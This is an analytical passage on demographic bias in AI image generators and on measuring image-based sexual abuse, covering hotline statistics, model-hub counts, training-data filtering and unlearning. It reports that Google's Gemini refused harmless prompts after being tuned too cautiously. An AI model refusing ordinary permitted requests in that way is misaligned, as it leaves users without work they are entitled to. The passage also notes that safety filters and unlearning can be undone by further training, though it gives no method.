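By 2026, popular generators no longer all tended to draw men. In January, Balestrio tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with four prompts that mean almost the same thing. Each model produced 400 pictures per prompt, and a program labelled the faces.

| Prompt | Women, Google | Women, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
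| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |

Across both models, 61.5% of the people were women, but this fairly balanced average does not represent either model. Race varied much less. The program classed 96.4% of all faces as white, and none of the 1,600 faces from Google's model as Black.

In November, Mucher and colleagues reported a larger audit of three generators: Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell, from the German company Black Forest Labs. They wanted prompts that hint at race through a job, surname or home town, without naming it, because American courts already accept such hints as evidence of discrimination. They used 50 prompts of each kind and made 100 pictures per prompt with each model.

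The average distance from American census data was 0.310 for Flux, 0.312 for Imagen and 0.452 for Stable Diffusion. All three underrepresented Black people. Imagen produced the fewest, 172 in 15,000 pictures, and fell below the census share for every prompt where that share was above 5%. Stable Diffusion was furthest from the census but produced the widest range of skin tones, so a model can do badly on one measure of diversity and well on another. The researchers chose fast, cheap versions of the models, and better versions might give different results.

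These audits used different prompts from the early ones, so comparing the two doesn't show how much generators have improved. Studies that give several models the same prompts are better for measuring that. *BiasIG* (2026) tested eight open models and found that all but the oldest, Stable Diffusion 1.5, drew men and women in fairly balanced numbers but did poorly on racial diversity. Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion’s Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, compared three versions of Stable Diffusion on 93 often stigmatised identities. The newest, XL, gave these people skin 13.53% darker than earlier versions did. Showing more dark-skinned people is therefore not always an improvement, because the roles they appear in also matter.

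### How filtering sexual images removed women

Some bias comes from attempts to prevent misuse. When OpenAI filtered sexual images out of its training data, it removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women. To test its filters for DALL·E 2, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier model, GLIDE, one on all the data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the first copy produced more images of men than of women, and the second produced almost only men.

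OpenAI then counted words in the captions. Filtering had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have fallen from 50% to about 48% of their combined total. This change is much smaller than the one in the pictures of CEOs, so an average over the whole dataset can hide a large effect on one subject.

OpenAI had set the filter to remove anything doubtful. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those pictures didn't break OpenAI's rules. A more precise filter would have removed fewer harmless pictures of women, and OpenAI narrowed its filters for DALL·E 3 partly for this reason.

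For DALL·E 2, OpenAI instead gave some of the remaining pictures more weight. Its example is a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, twice as many cats as dogs remain. Counting each remaining dog twice in training restores the balance.

Real pictures don't come in two neat groups, so OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. It then gave each remaining picture the weight

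$$w = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid \text{image})}{P(\text{filtered} \mid \text{image})}$$

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, filtering has made similar pictures scarce, so the picture gets a weight of 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4. With these weights, the changes in the frequency of "man" and "woman" shrank to about 1%, and the model's pictures became much more like those of the copy trained on unfiltered data.

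Reweighting corrects only the bias that the filter added. The model trained without the filter already drew too many male CEOs, and the reweighted model did too. Extra weight also can't replace the variety of the deleted pictures, because it only makes the model learn more from those that remain. Developers can filter sexual images and still represent women well if they check what else a filter removes.

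### Rewriting vague prompts

A developer can also change the prompt instead of the model. In an early trial of DALL·E 3, OpenAI found that the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female. It therefore instructed ChatGPT to add more varied descriptions of people to vague prompts, such as "a portrait of a veterinarian", before passing them to DALL·E 3. OpenAI also tested having another language model rewrite the prompts a second time.

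| Instructions to ChatGPT | No second rewriting | Second rewriting by GPT-4 | Second rewriting by a specially trained GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Changed to increase diversity | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

The scores measure how well the rewritten prompts matched what OpenAI wanted, not who appeared in the pictures, and OpenAI cautions that they are meaningful only relative to each other. OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0. The best version scored 77.1, but it rewrote prompts a second time, which would have made the system slower and more complex.

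Rewriting prompts to correct bias can easily go too far. In one of OpenAI's examples, it added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to the potato citizens in a scene about tiny potato kings. In another, adding "Japanese" to a description of an old man reading in a park changed the background as well as the man. OpenAI also acknowledged that its chosen mix of people might not match the population of any particular country or culture.

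Instructions that make one model's images more diverse may not work on another. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) tested prompts that asked for diversity in images of people in five occupations. Google's Imagen 4 and the open model Stable Diffusion XL Turbo produced a much wider range of people, while DALL·E 3 changed little. Grok-2 Image often overcorrected, replacing one uniform set of people with another.

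Other corrections change the model or how it processes a prompt. Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, take the list of numbers that encodes a prompt and remove the parts that most strongly distinguish groups such as men and women. This doesn't require retraining, but it costs some picture quality and makes the pictures follow the prompt less closely. They score fairness as

$$1 - \frac{\sum_i |p_i - 1/k|}{2(1 - 1/k)}$$

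where $p_i$ is the share of group $i$ and $k$ is the number of groups. Equal shares score 1. If 90% of the people in an occupation are men and a generator matches this exactly, it scores only 0.2, although its distance from labour statistics is zero. A developer has to choose a baseline before it can correct bias, just as an auditor has to before measuring it.

### Google suspends pictures of people

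Google launched an image feature in its Gemini chatbot at the start of February 2024. Within weeks, users were sharing historically inaccurate pictures, including some of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings (Gizmodo, 2024). Gemini also seemed to refuse requests for pictures of white people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) reports that critics, including Elon Musk, called Google "woke".

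Google then paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people. On 23 February, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, admitted in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that some pictures were "inaccurate or even offensive" and gave two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes both causes.

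A system that corrects for bias by varying race has to distinguish between requests that leave race open, such as "a doctor", and requests where the historical context mostly determines race even though the user doesn't mention it, such as "a Viking". If it adds variety whenever the user hasn't specified race, it will get the first request right and the second one wrong.

Developers rarely withdraw access because of how a generator represents people, and in this case the trigger was an attempt to reduce bias. Ordinary stereotypes had not had the same effect, as Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2 stayed available while auditors were reporting that both underrepresented women. The suspension is therefore better evidence of what embarrasses a company than of how much harm biased pictures do.

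The suspension was also narrow, covering only pictures of people. Google later restored the ability to generate them, and by September 2025 researchers were auditing how its models depicted people in different jobs. The suspension gave Google time to fix an overcorrection, but Balestrio's results from January 2026 suggest that such a fix doesn't ensure diversity. Google's model drew white women for almost every vague prompt. Balestrio used the model through its programming interface, and the chatbot may have behaved differently.

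### Whether biased pictures change what people think

Bias is a stronger reason to restrict image generators if biased pictures affect people's beliefs or behaviour. Bianchi and colleagues cite decades of psychological research linking repeated exposure to stereotyped images with discrimination and hostility. Most of that research is about other media, but a few experiments have used AI-generated images.

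Mucher and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sim and others, who found that seeing biased AI output increased people's implicit bias. Psychologists often measure implicit bias by how quickly someone associates a group with good or bad words. By contrast, *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* (2025) describes an experiment by Dasgupta and Greenwald in which people showed less implicit racial bias after seeing pictures of admired Black people and disliked white people. But it notes that researchers still doubt how well such techniques work.

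*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) tested judgements about job candidates. Raters gave AI-generated faces an average of 5.75 out of 7 for attractiveness, and real faces 2.99. In a second study, participants decided whether to advance candidates to an interview. They advanced a profile with an AI-generated face 84.8% of the time and one with a real face 82.5% of the time, but this difference was not statistically significant. More importantly, participants who had first seen AI-generated faces judged the real candidates they saw afterwards more harshly.

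This is good evidence that generated pictures can change how people judge a real person. But the experiment was about beauty, and the effect may come from contrast with unusually attractive faces, so it doesn't establish that pictures of male doctors make people think less of female doctors. Years of exposure to generated pictures mixed with films, adverts and real people are also hard to reproduce in any experiment. The evidence is strong enough to make correcting bias worthwhile, but not to reliably estimate the harm per picture.

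### Whether to hold a biased model back

The best argument for delaying public release is the scale of use. Bianchi and colleagues worried that people were already making millions of pictures a day in 2022, for purposes from children's books to news. Delay helped with DALL·E 3, because pictures made by a small group revealed the skew and OpenAI changed the system before launch. This supports a short trial with a plan to fix any problems found, rather than keeping the public out indefinitely.

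Biased pictures could also enter the training data of later models. Suppose women make up 39% of the doctors in ordinary photographs, matching their share of doctors in the American workforce, and 7% of those in generated pictures, as Bloomberg's audit found. If one in ten pictures of doctors in the next dataset is AI-generated, the share of women falls to about 36%. If half are, it falls to 23%, and a model that exaggerates the skew will lower it further. Limiting a generator's output slows this decline, but so does removing or reweighting generated pictures before training, which doesn't affect ordinary users.

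A restriction leaves the remaining pictures just as biased, and it may also send people from one generator to a more biased one. In 2023, someone who switched from Stable Diffusion to DALL·E 2 would have been using the more skewed of the two, according to Luccioni and colleagues' figures. A school or company can choose better by comparing audits before it buys a generator. Governments have less freedom to act, at least in the United States. Mucher and colleagues argue that a public body that required developers to meet demographic targets might be unlawfully forcing them to express a message, but that requiring them to disclose measurements is easier to defend.

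Restrictions can also hinder audits. Researchers can count the people in a hosted generator's pictures without having its weights, as Balestrio did, but it is much harder to find out why the counts come out as they do. Bianchi and colleagues focused on Stable Diffusion because its parts were open to inspection. They also found that DALL·E 2's pictures of workers had a range of skin tones, while Luccioni and colleagues found it the most skewed of their three generators. The two studies used different methods, but OpenAI may also have been rewriting prompts during one and not the other. Luccioni and colleagues couldn't tell whether OpenAI was rewriting their prompts, or even whether they were using the same model from one day to the next.

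Outsiders also need deeper access to correct bias in a model. Fu and colleagues could test their correction on Stable Diffusion because they could replace the encoded prompt. A hosted service that accepts only words doesn't allow this. Shevlane's compromise, in which approved researchers examine a hosted model without copying it, could meet many of these needs. The developer could give auditors a fixed version of the model, show them the rewritten prompts and let them turn the rewriting off.

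There is some evidence that outside audits can change a closed product. Balestrio describes researchers who found that commercial face-analysis programs misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. After the researchers published their results, the companies they had named updated their programs and substantially narrowed the gap.

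## Counts and surveys of image misuse

Researchers study sexual fakes by counting the traces that abuse leaves or by asking people what has happened to them. They can't generate the images themselves, as they would in a bias audit, because making them is the harm, and the people who do make them mostly work in private. Counts and surveys both find a lot of abuse, but their results differ on how fast it is growing and who the victims are.

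### Models made to draw one person

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted fine-tuned variants on Civitai and Hugging Face up to the end of 2024. On Civitai they collected all 34,439 variants that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", nearly all of which were for making realistic pictures of one real person. People had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times since the site opened in November 2022, an average of about 430 times each.

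The tag was used loosely. More than 1,000 of the variants also had an Instagram tag, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Some uploaders said they had trained a variant on as few as 20 pictures, and according to one tutorial, a good home computer could produce results in 15 minutes. Almost anyone with a social media account could therefore become a subject.

Hawkins and colleagues hand-labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, another family of open models, to identify their subjects. About 2,080 depicted real people, 96% of whom were women.

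Just over 2,800 users had uploaded the "Celebrity" variants. Half of these users had uploaded only one, while one user had uploaded 975. Tips on the site totaled only about $1,500 for all the variants, so tips can't have been the main motive.

The study counted the variants people could download, not the images they made with them. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures with the variants. Someone may download a model of an actor to put the actor on a birthday card, and one download can lead to no sexual images or to thousands. Only 0.2% of the variants had the tag "nude", though 14.5% had the tag "sexy". These shares probably understate the sexual use, because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to choose vague tags. The count also leaves out variants that people shared privately and describes Civitai before May 2025,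 when the site banned models of real people.

Among the variants labelled by hand, 18% of those on Civitai depicted real people, compared with 4% on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's rules prohibited content published without the consent of the people in it, while Civitai's were less clear. This difference in rules may explain some of the gap, but the two sites also attract different users. Civitai's ban on realistic models of children seems to have worked better than its other rules, since Hawkins and colleagues found no such models there.

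### Visitors, search results and requests

Nudifiers don't publish how many pictures they make, so researchers have estimated their traffic. Kamachee and colleagues cite a 2023 report by Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, which found that 34 providers of sexual fakes had more than 24 million unique visitors in September of that year. Spam advertising these services had increased by more than 2,000% since January. The visitor count measures interest rather than the number of victims, because some visitors make nothing and others make fakes of several people.

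Model hubs are easier to search, but the results are hard to interpret. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words that often appear in the names of models for making sexual fakes, and got more than 29,000 results. One of the words was "realistic", which many harmless models also use, and the researchers caution that a matching name isn't a clear sign of abuse.

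The most direct method is to read the requests themselves, but outsiders can do this only if users make them in public. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examined 50,041 public image conversations with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, and found that Grok had probably fulfilled an explicit request for a non-consensual intimate image in about 3% of them.

### AI images of child sexual abuse

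The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed, publishes the most detailed counts of AI images. *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that IWF analysts recorded 449,298 images of child sexual abuse in 2025, of which 4,586, or 1%, were AI-generated. The analysts count an AI image if it is realistic enough to pass for a photograph.

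The IWF found 6,310 AI images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in the whole of 2025, according to bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). That percentage is based on a 2025 total of 4,512, the figure given in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). With the original 2025 total of 4,586, the increase is 38%.

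The trend depends heavily on what the IWF counts. The webpage figures come from The Japan Times, and the video figures come from the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026).

| What the IWF counted | Earlier period | Later period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webpages with AI material | 42 (first half of 2024) | 210 (first half of 2025) | 5 times as many |
| AI videos | 13 (2024) | 3,443 (2025) | 265 times as many |
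| AI images and videos together | About 7,000 (2024) | 8,029 (2025) | Up 14% |
| AI images | About 7,000 (2024) | 4,586 (2025) | Down by about a third |
| AI images | 4,586 (2025) | 6,310 (first half of 2026) | Up 38% in half the time |

The IWF didn't announce the fall in images, but it follows from the 14% increase that *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports for images and videos combined. A 14% increase to 8,029 implies about 7,000 items in 2024, only 13 of them videos. The 2026 figure therefore looks less dramatic compared with 2024 than with 2025. If analysts keep finding images at the same rate, the total for 2026 will still be about 80% higher than in 2024.

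Offenders probably did not make a third fewer images in 2025. The IWF can count only what its analysts find, and a few discoveries can change the total greatly because some offenders make large sets of pictures of one child. The images are also becoming harder to recognise as AI-generated. Analysts used to look for an overly polished appearance, but many AI images are now grainy and badly lit, like ordinary photographs. The IWF says its analysts often identify an image as AI-generated only because they know the victim. As generators improve, more AI images will be mistaken for photographs and left out of the count.

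AI images made up about 1% of the images that the IWF recorded in 2025, so even a perfect restriction on image generators would have left about 99% of them. This small share is evidence against claims that most images of this kind of abuse are now made with AI. But the AI images were more often of the most severe kind (23%, compared with 15% of the others), and some show real victims of past abuse in new scenes.

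Reports from children seeking help are closer to a count of victims. The IWF and Childline, a British counselling service, run Report Remove, which helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down. The IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) records 397 reports in 2025 that included pictures the child believed someone had faked, and 420 in the first half of 2026, about twice the previous year's rate. Analysts confirmed that the images were illegal in 221 of the 2025 cases and 268 of the 2026 cases. "Faked" is the child's own judgement and covers any kind of editing, so some of the pictures may not involve AI. Growing awareness of the service could also account for part of the increase.

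### Why American hotline reports rose to 1.5 million

American technology companies report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) through its CyberTipline. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Taken at face value, these figures mean the problem grew to about 22 times its size between 2024 and 2025.

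Most of that increase had nothing to do with AI-generated images. The reporting form has a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies tick it for different things, including AI-generated images, written prompts, and old photographs that someone has uploaded to an AI tool.

In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 of these reports, 380,000 of them from Amazon. Amazon had scanned its AI training data for files whose digital fingerprints matched those of known abuse images, and it told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. It had also set the scan to flag doubtful matches, so many of the files probably weren't abuse images. Newspapers had meanwhile reported a flood of AI-generated abuse images, and a press release for a Senate bill repeated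 the claim.

Amazon sent 1.1 million reports over the whole year. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) says that they contained nothing investigators could act on. Amazon's defence, which Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes, is that it had warned NCMEC of this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024. NCMEC's breakdown of the 2025 reports, in rounded minimum figures, shows how little of the total concerns finished AI images:

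| What the report involved | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1,100,000 |
| Users putting abuse files into AI tools without a written prompt | 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to know what | 133,000 |
| Users uploading a file and writing a prompt to try to make abuse images | 30,000 |
| Abuse images that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
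| Users making or possessing AI-generated abuse images | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as sexual chat | 3,000 |

Only the 7,000 reports in the second-to-last row clearly involve finished AI-generated images, which is less than 0.5% of the total. That figure understates the problem, because some of the people who uploaded files must have got the picture they wanted, and one report can contain many files. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies labelled only about 11,000. Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026 that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse images. She was right about Amazon's reports, but the staff labels suggest that the number of AI-generated images is far from negligible.

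Removing Amazon's reports leaves about 400,000 for 2025, six times the 2024 total of 67,000. But that total may include about 31,000 reports that Amazon's AI division sent in 2024. If it includes all of them, removing Amazon from both years leaves about 36,000 reports in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, an elevenfold increase.

Better detection accounts for some of the remaining growth. MediaPost cites an estimate that OpenAI sent 80 times as many reports in the first half of 2025 as a year earlier. Because OpenAI reports the abuse images it catches, the hotline total rises when its controls stop an offender. When someone makes such images with an open model at home, there is no host to report them. Hotline figures can therefore make a careful host look worse than a careless one, so they are not a sound basis for ranking generators by how much abuse they enable.

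Changes in the law affect the totals as well. After Congress widened the duty to report child sex trafficking, reports from online platforms rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes this increase directly to the law and thinks the new figure is more realistic.

The number of children whom investigators have identified is much smaller than the number of reports or files. NCMEC counts more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated abuse images in 2024 and 2025, and in many of these cases the offender knew the child. This is a minimum, since most victims never come to an investigator's attention.

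### What people say when asked

Surveys can reach victims who never contact a hotline. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports a mid-2023 survey of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries. Of the respondents, 22.6% said someone had taken, created, shared or threatened to share nude or sexual images of them without their consent. Most of this abuse involves ordinary photographs and videos.

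Umbach and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Umbach and others, in which 1.2% of respondents said that someone had made deepfake nude or sexual images of them. In a country with 50 million adults, that would be 600,000 people, far more than any hotline has recorded. But a rate this low is sensitive to careless answers. If one respondent in 200 ticked the box by mistake, the true rate would be about 0.7%. The true rate could also be higher than 1.2%, because people don't always know that someone has made a fake of them.

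More men than women reported deepfakes of themselves in that survey, although 96% of the people depicted in Hawkins and colleagues' variants were women. The two findings are compatible because the variants mostly depict women who are at least somewhat famous, and a survey of the general public will include hardly any of them. Some of the men may also have been targets of sexual blackmail, which several surveys have found to be more common among men. In the 2025 paper, men and women reported image-based abuse equally often, but the women described worse effects.

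Umbach and colleagues also help explain why hotlines miss so many cases. Of the people who had experienced any kind of image-based abuse, 38.8% had reported it to someone, such as a platform, and 14.3% had only told people they knew. Another 30.9% had told nobody, and the rest preferred not to answer. If victims of AI fakes behave the same way, which they may not, reports to platforms and authorities will miss about half of cases or more.

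The survey left out children, who are at particular risk from classmates. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and another in which 13% of British teenagers had experienced a sexual deepfake. Half the pupils at a school may hear about a single fake, so the 15% is consistent with a very small number of cases. "Experienced" could mean that a teenager had seen, received, made or appeared in a fake. These surveys measure how many young people come into contact with the problem, which matters for schools, but neither measures the share who were victims, so their figures can't be compared with the 1.2% for adults.

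### Which models people use for sexual content

If most abuse depends on a few models, their developers and the hubs that carry them could do a lot to limit it. Kamachee and colleagues tested this for video. They took the ten most popular families of open video models and counted search results for each one on Reddit, on Civitai and on a site that archives Civitai's models. They then divided each model's share of the sexual results by its share of the other results:

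$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of sexual results}}{\text{share of non-sexual results}}$$

On Reddit, Alibaba's Wan 2.x had 40.1% of the results in sexual forums and 15.8% of those in ordinary ones, so its ratio was 2.54. A ratio above 1 means that a model is more prominent in sexual content than its general popularity would suggest. Kamachee and colleagues single out four models:

| Model | Posts on Reddit | Variants on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
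|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | No data |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |

Sexual content is clearly concentrated in a few models. Wan and Stable Video Diffusion together accounted for 86% of the results in the sexual forums, and Wan alone accounted for 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai. The ratios are less convincing. Only Wan is above 1 in every column, and LTX-Video is close to zero in two of the three. Wan also accounted for 91% of the non-sexual videos on Civitai, so it dominates both kinds of video there.

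A generator that is popular for all kinds of uses can have a low ratio and still do a great deal of harm. Kamachee and colleagues also found a ratio of only 0.58 on Reddit for Grok Imagine, a hosted generator that allows sexual videos. A few weeks later, users were making sexual images of real people with Grok on a large scale.

Search results are a rough measure. For example, a search for the model Cosmos may well return videos about space. The shares also cover only the ten open model families, so they can't show how much sexual content comes from open models rather than hosted models or nudifiers.

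The biggest weakness is that sexual content isn't necessarily abuse. It may show invented people, cartoon characters or adults who have agreed to it. Kamachee and colleagues assume that it is a fair guide to abuse. They didn't search for abusive images directly because doing so would raise ethical and legal problems. They looked for one obvious source of error, models that people use mainly for sexual cartoons, and found none among the ten.

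Hawkins and colleagues' figures for image models allow a partial test of this assumption, and the result is not encouraging:

| | Variants labelled as sexual | Variants depicting real people |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 3.7% | 7.3% |
| Flux | 4.8% | 29% |

The two model families had similar shares of openly sexual variants, but Flux had four times the share of variants depicting real people. Measuring only sexual content would have missed most of that difference. The comparison is imperfect because many uploaders hid the sexual purpose of their models, and not every model of a real person is for sexual images. But it is a good reason to treat the video study as stronger evidence about where people make pornography than about where they abuse others.

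### Political fakes, fraud and provenance marks

In 2022, Casper and colleagues argued that politicians and researchers paid too much attention to deepfakes as misinformation, which threatened people in power, and too little to sexual deepfakes. They cited an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic. That estimate predates current generators. A count of videos is also a poor measure of their influence, because a single fake of a politician can reach millions of voters and a fake nude may do its damage within one classroom.

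A sexual fake can humiliate its victim even when everyone knows it is fake, but political fakes and most frauds work only if people believe them. The usual remedy for deception is therefore a provenance mark, such as the metadata and hidden watermark that OpenAI adds to its images, which can remove the false belief and leave the picture available. Limits on access are less precise against deception, because the same picture of a president in handcuffs can be satire on one page and a lie on another, and the generator has no information about where it will end up. Hawkins and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires providers of generators to mark their output.

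Marks have serious limits, however. Metadata can disappear when someone takes a screenshot, and a person who runs an open model can leave the mark out. The people most determined to deceive are the most likely to leave it out. In an invented example, 1,000 pictures of a politician are in circulation, 100 are fake, and half of the fakes have a mark. Of the 950 unmarked pictures, 50 are fake, or about one in 19. Viewers who take a missing mark as proof that a picture is real will be easier to fool than they were before marks were in use.

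Guilty people can also dismiss real pictures as fake. The IWF describes offenders who claim that genuine evidence of child abuse is AI-generated. The lack of an AI mark on a picture doesn't disprove the claim, because many AI-generated pictures have none.

Someone also has to look for the mark and pass the information on. The hotline's form has let companies flag individual files as AI-generated since October 2023, yet NCMEC's staff labelled about 14 times as many files as the companies did. The companies may not have known which files were AI-generated, and a reliable mark would help with that. It would not help if they knew but didn't flag the files.

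Some frauds work even when the victim knows the picture is fake. NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused to send a nude picture, and the offender generated one and used it as blackmail. The child is frightened of what other people will think. A mark showing that the picture is AI-generated might reassure the child a little, but controls that stop the offender from making the picture would help far more.

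Kamachee and colleagues value marks in AI-generated images for showing researchers how people use the generators, but don't think the marks reduce abuse directly. If most generators left a mark that survived copying, investigators could trace more images to the model that made them and would rely less on search results and checkboxes.

### How much AI adds to the total

None of these counts measures how much abuse would have happened without AI image generators. People were already making sexual fakes with older tools. The count of AI images rises in the same way whether an offender who used to edit photographs switches to a generator, which leaves the number of victims unchanged, or a teenager who would never have learned Photoshop starts using one, which adds a victim.

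Uploads of "Celebrity" variants to Civitai jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then, 44% of the new Flux add-ons on the site depicted real people. The timing suggests that a better open model increased activity, though some uploaders would otherwise have used Stable Diffusion, and the site itself was growing.

The totals are uncertain, but the bigger problem for a decision about access is that they combine offenders who would give up without an easy tool and offenders who would find another way. A count taken at one moment can't separate the two groups. To separate them, researchers have to track what happens when an easy tool disappears or a new one arrives.

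## Comparisons before and after access changed

Stability AI released three generations of Stable Diffusion in less than a year, and it seems to have strictly filtered adult images out of the training data for only one of them. Version 1 came out in August 2022 and was trained on weakly filtered web images. The company used a classifier to remove adult images before training version 2, which it released that November. XL followed in July 2023, and Stability AI didn't explain in the technical report how it treated such images. Comparing the three is one of the few ways to find out whether filtering training data works outside a laboratory.

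### Sexual use of three versions of Stable Diffusion

Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for content linked to each version. They added up the hits for three common words for sexual or nude content, then counted the variants with a sexual tag. The last row of the table follows from their ratios.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult images in the training data | Weakly filtered | Filtered out | Not disclosed |
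| Search hits for sexual content | 179,345 or more | 128 | 300,000 or more |
| Variants tagged as sexual | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Sexual variants for each other variant | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Other variants (calculated) | About 76,000 | About 930 | About 28,000 |

Sexual use almost vanished with version 2 and returned with XL. The search hits don't show whether version 1 or XL had more of it, because Civitai displays at most 100,000 results per search. One of the three searches for version 1 exceeded that limit, and the total for XL suggests that all three of its searches did too.

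The variant counts suggest that the filter was only part of the reason for the drop, because people made few variants of version 2 for any purpose. Version 1 has about 199 times as many sexual variants as version 2, but it also has about 81 times as many others:

$$\frac{37{,}075}{186} \approx 199 \approx 81 \times 2.45$$

Most of the gap therefore comes from version 2's general unpopularity. With version 1's ratio of sexual to other variants, version 2 would have had about 456 sexual variants alongside its 930 others. It had 186, about 60% fewer.

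However, the filter may have caused much of version 2's unpopularity. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who wrote that people abandoned it because it couldn't make sexual content, and another who found it poor for celebrities and artists too. If the filter drove most users away, it accounts for far more than 60% of the drop, but it also made the model less attractive for harmless uses.

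*Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023) notes that version 2 also had a different text encoder, the part that turns a prompt into numbers, so prompts that worked well with version 1 may have worked badly with version 2. It also notes that version 2.1 used a much looser filter than 2.0. Kamachee and colleagues' counts cover both, so loosening the filter evidently didn't win many users back. Version 2 may have had a bad reputation by then. It was also the newest version for only about eight months.

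Tests of the models themselves avoid the problem of popularity. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) reports that version 1.5 consistently generated many unsafe images, while 2.1 generated less sexual content when prompts contained explicit sexual words. But filtering didn't remove the ability completely. In *Forget-Me-Not* (2023), version 2.1 consistently generated nude people when the researchers asked for them directly.

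Another safeguard may be more effective than filtering alone. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) tested a method that steers a picture away from inappropriate content while the model is generating it. Version 1.4 with this method did better on the researchers' benchmark than version 2 with filtered data alone, and using both did best. But the benchmark also covers subjects such as violence, which the filter wasn't meant to remove. And because steering is a separate step in the program, anyone running their own copy can leave it out.

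The filter made version 2 less useful for sexual content, but it may have had almost no effect on the total number of sexual pictures people made, because they could keep using version 1. A filter in version 1 might have had a much larger effect, because at that time people had no comparable open model to go back to.

XL's popularity for sexual content makes it unlikely that interest had simply faded. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) examines variants advertised for purposes that model hubs prohibit or restrict, about three quarters of them sexual. Of the variants with a known base model, about 64% were built on XL or models derived from it. Kamachee and colleagues infer that Stability AI had resumed training on adult images after users complained. That is plausible, but the company hasn't disclosed enough to confirm it.

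A model can be widely used for sexual content even when its developer reports filtering the training data. Alibaba reported filtering inappropriate content from the training data of its video model Wan 2.1, yet Wan became the leading open model for sexual videos. The filter may have been weak, or users may have added the missing ability through further training. Alibaba didn't answer Kamachee and colleagues' request for details, so outsiders can't tell which.

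### Removing an ability after training

A developer can also train a finished model further to remove an ability, which is known as machine unlearning. The developer chooses a concept, such as nudity, and adjusts the model's parameters until prompts for that concept produce something else. *Forget-Me-Not* reports doing this to Stable Diffusion 2.1 with only eight nude pictures, which the model itself had generated. In the paper's examples, the prompt that had reliably produced nudity no longer did so afterwards.

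As with training-data filtering, users can't simply switch unlearning off. But Kamachee and colleagues describe most current methods as brittle, because unusual prompts or a little further training can partly restore the removed ability. One likely reason is that unlearning often weakens the link between a word and a kind of picture without fully removing the model's ability to draw it.

Newer methods try to make the ability hard to relearn. Broadly, the developer imitates an attacker by training the model on forbidden pictures, then adjusts the parameters so that this training works badly. The developer also checks that the model can still learn from harmless pictures, since an open model that nobody can adapt would be much less valuable.

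Kamachee and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Abdalla and others that resisted up to 2,500 steps of further training on sexual content. Each step slightly adjusts the model's parameters after it processes a batch of images. The model could still learn from harmless images.

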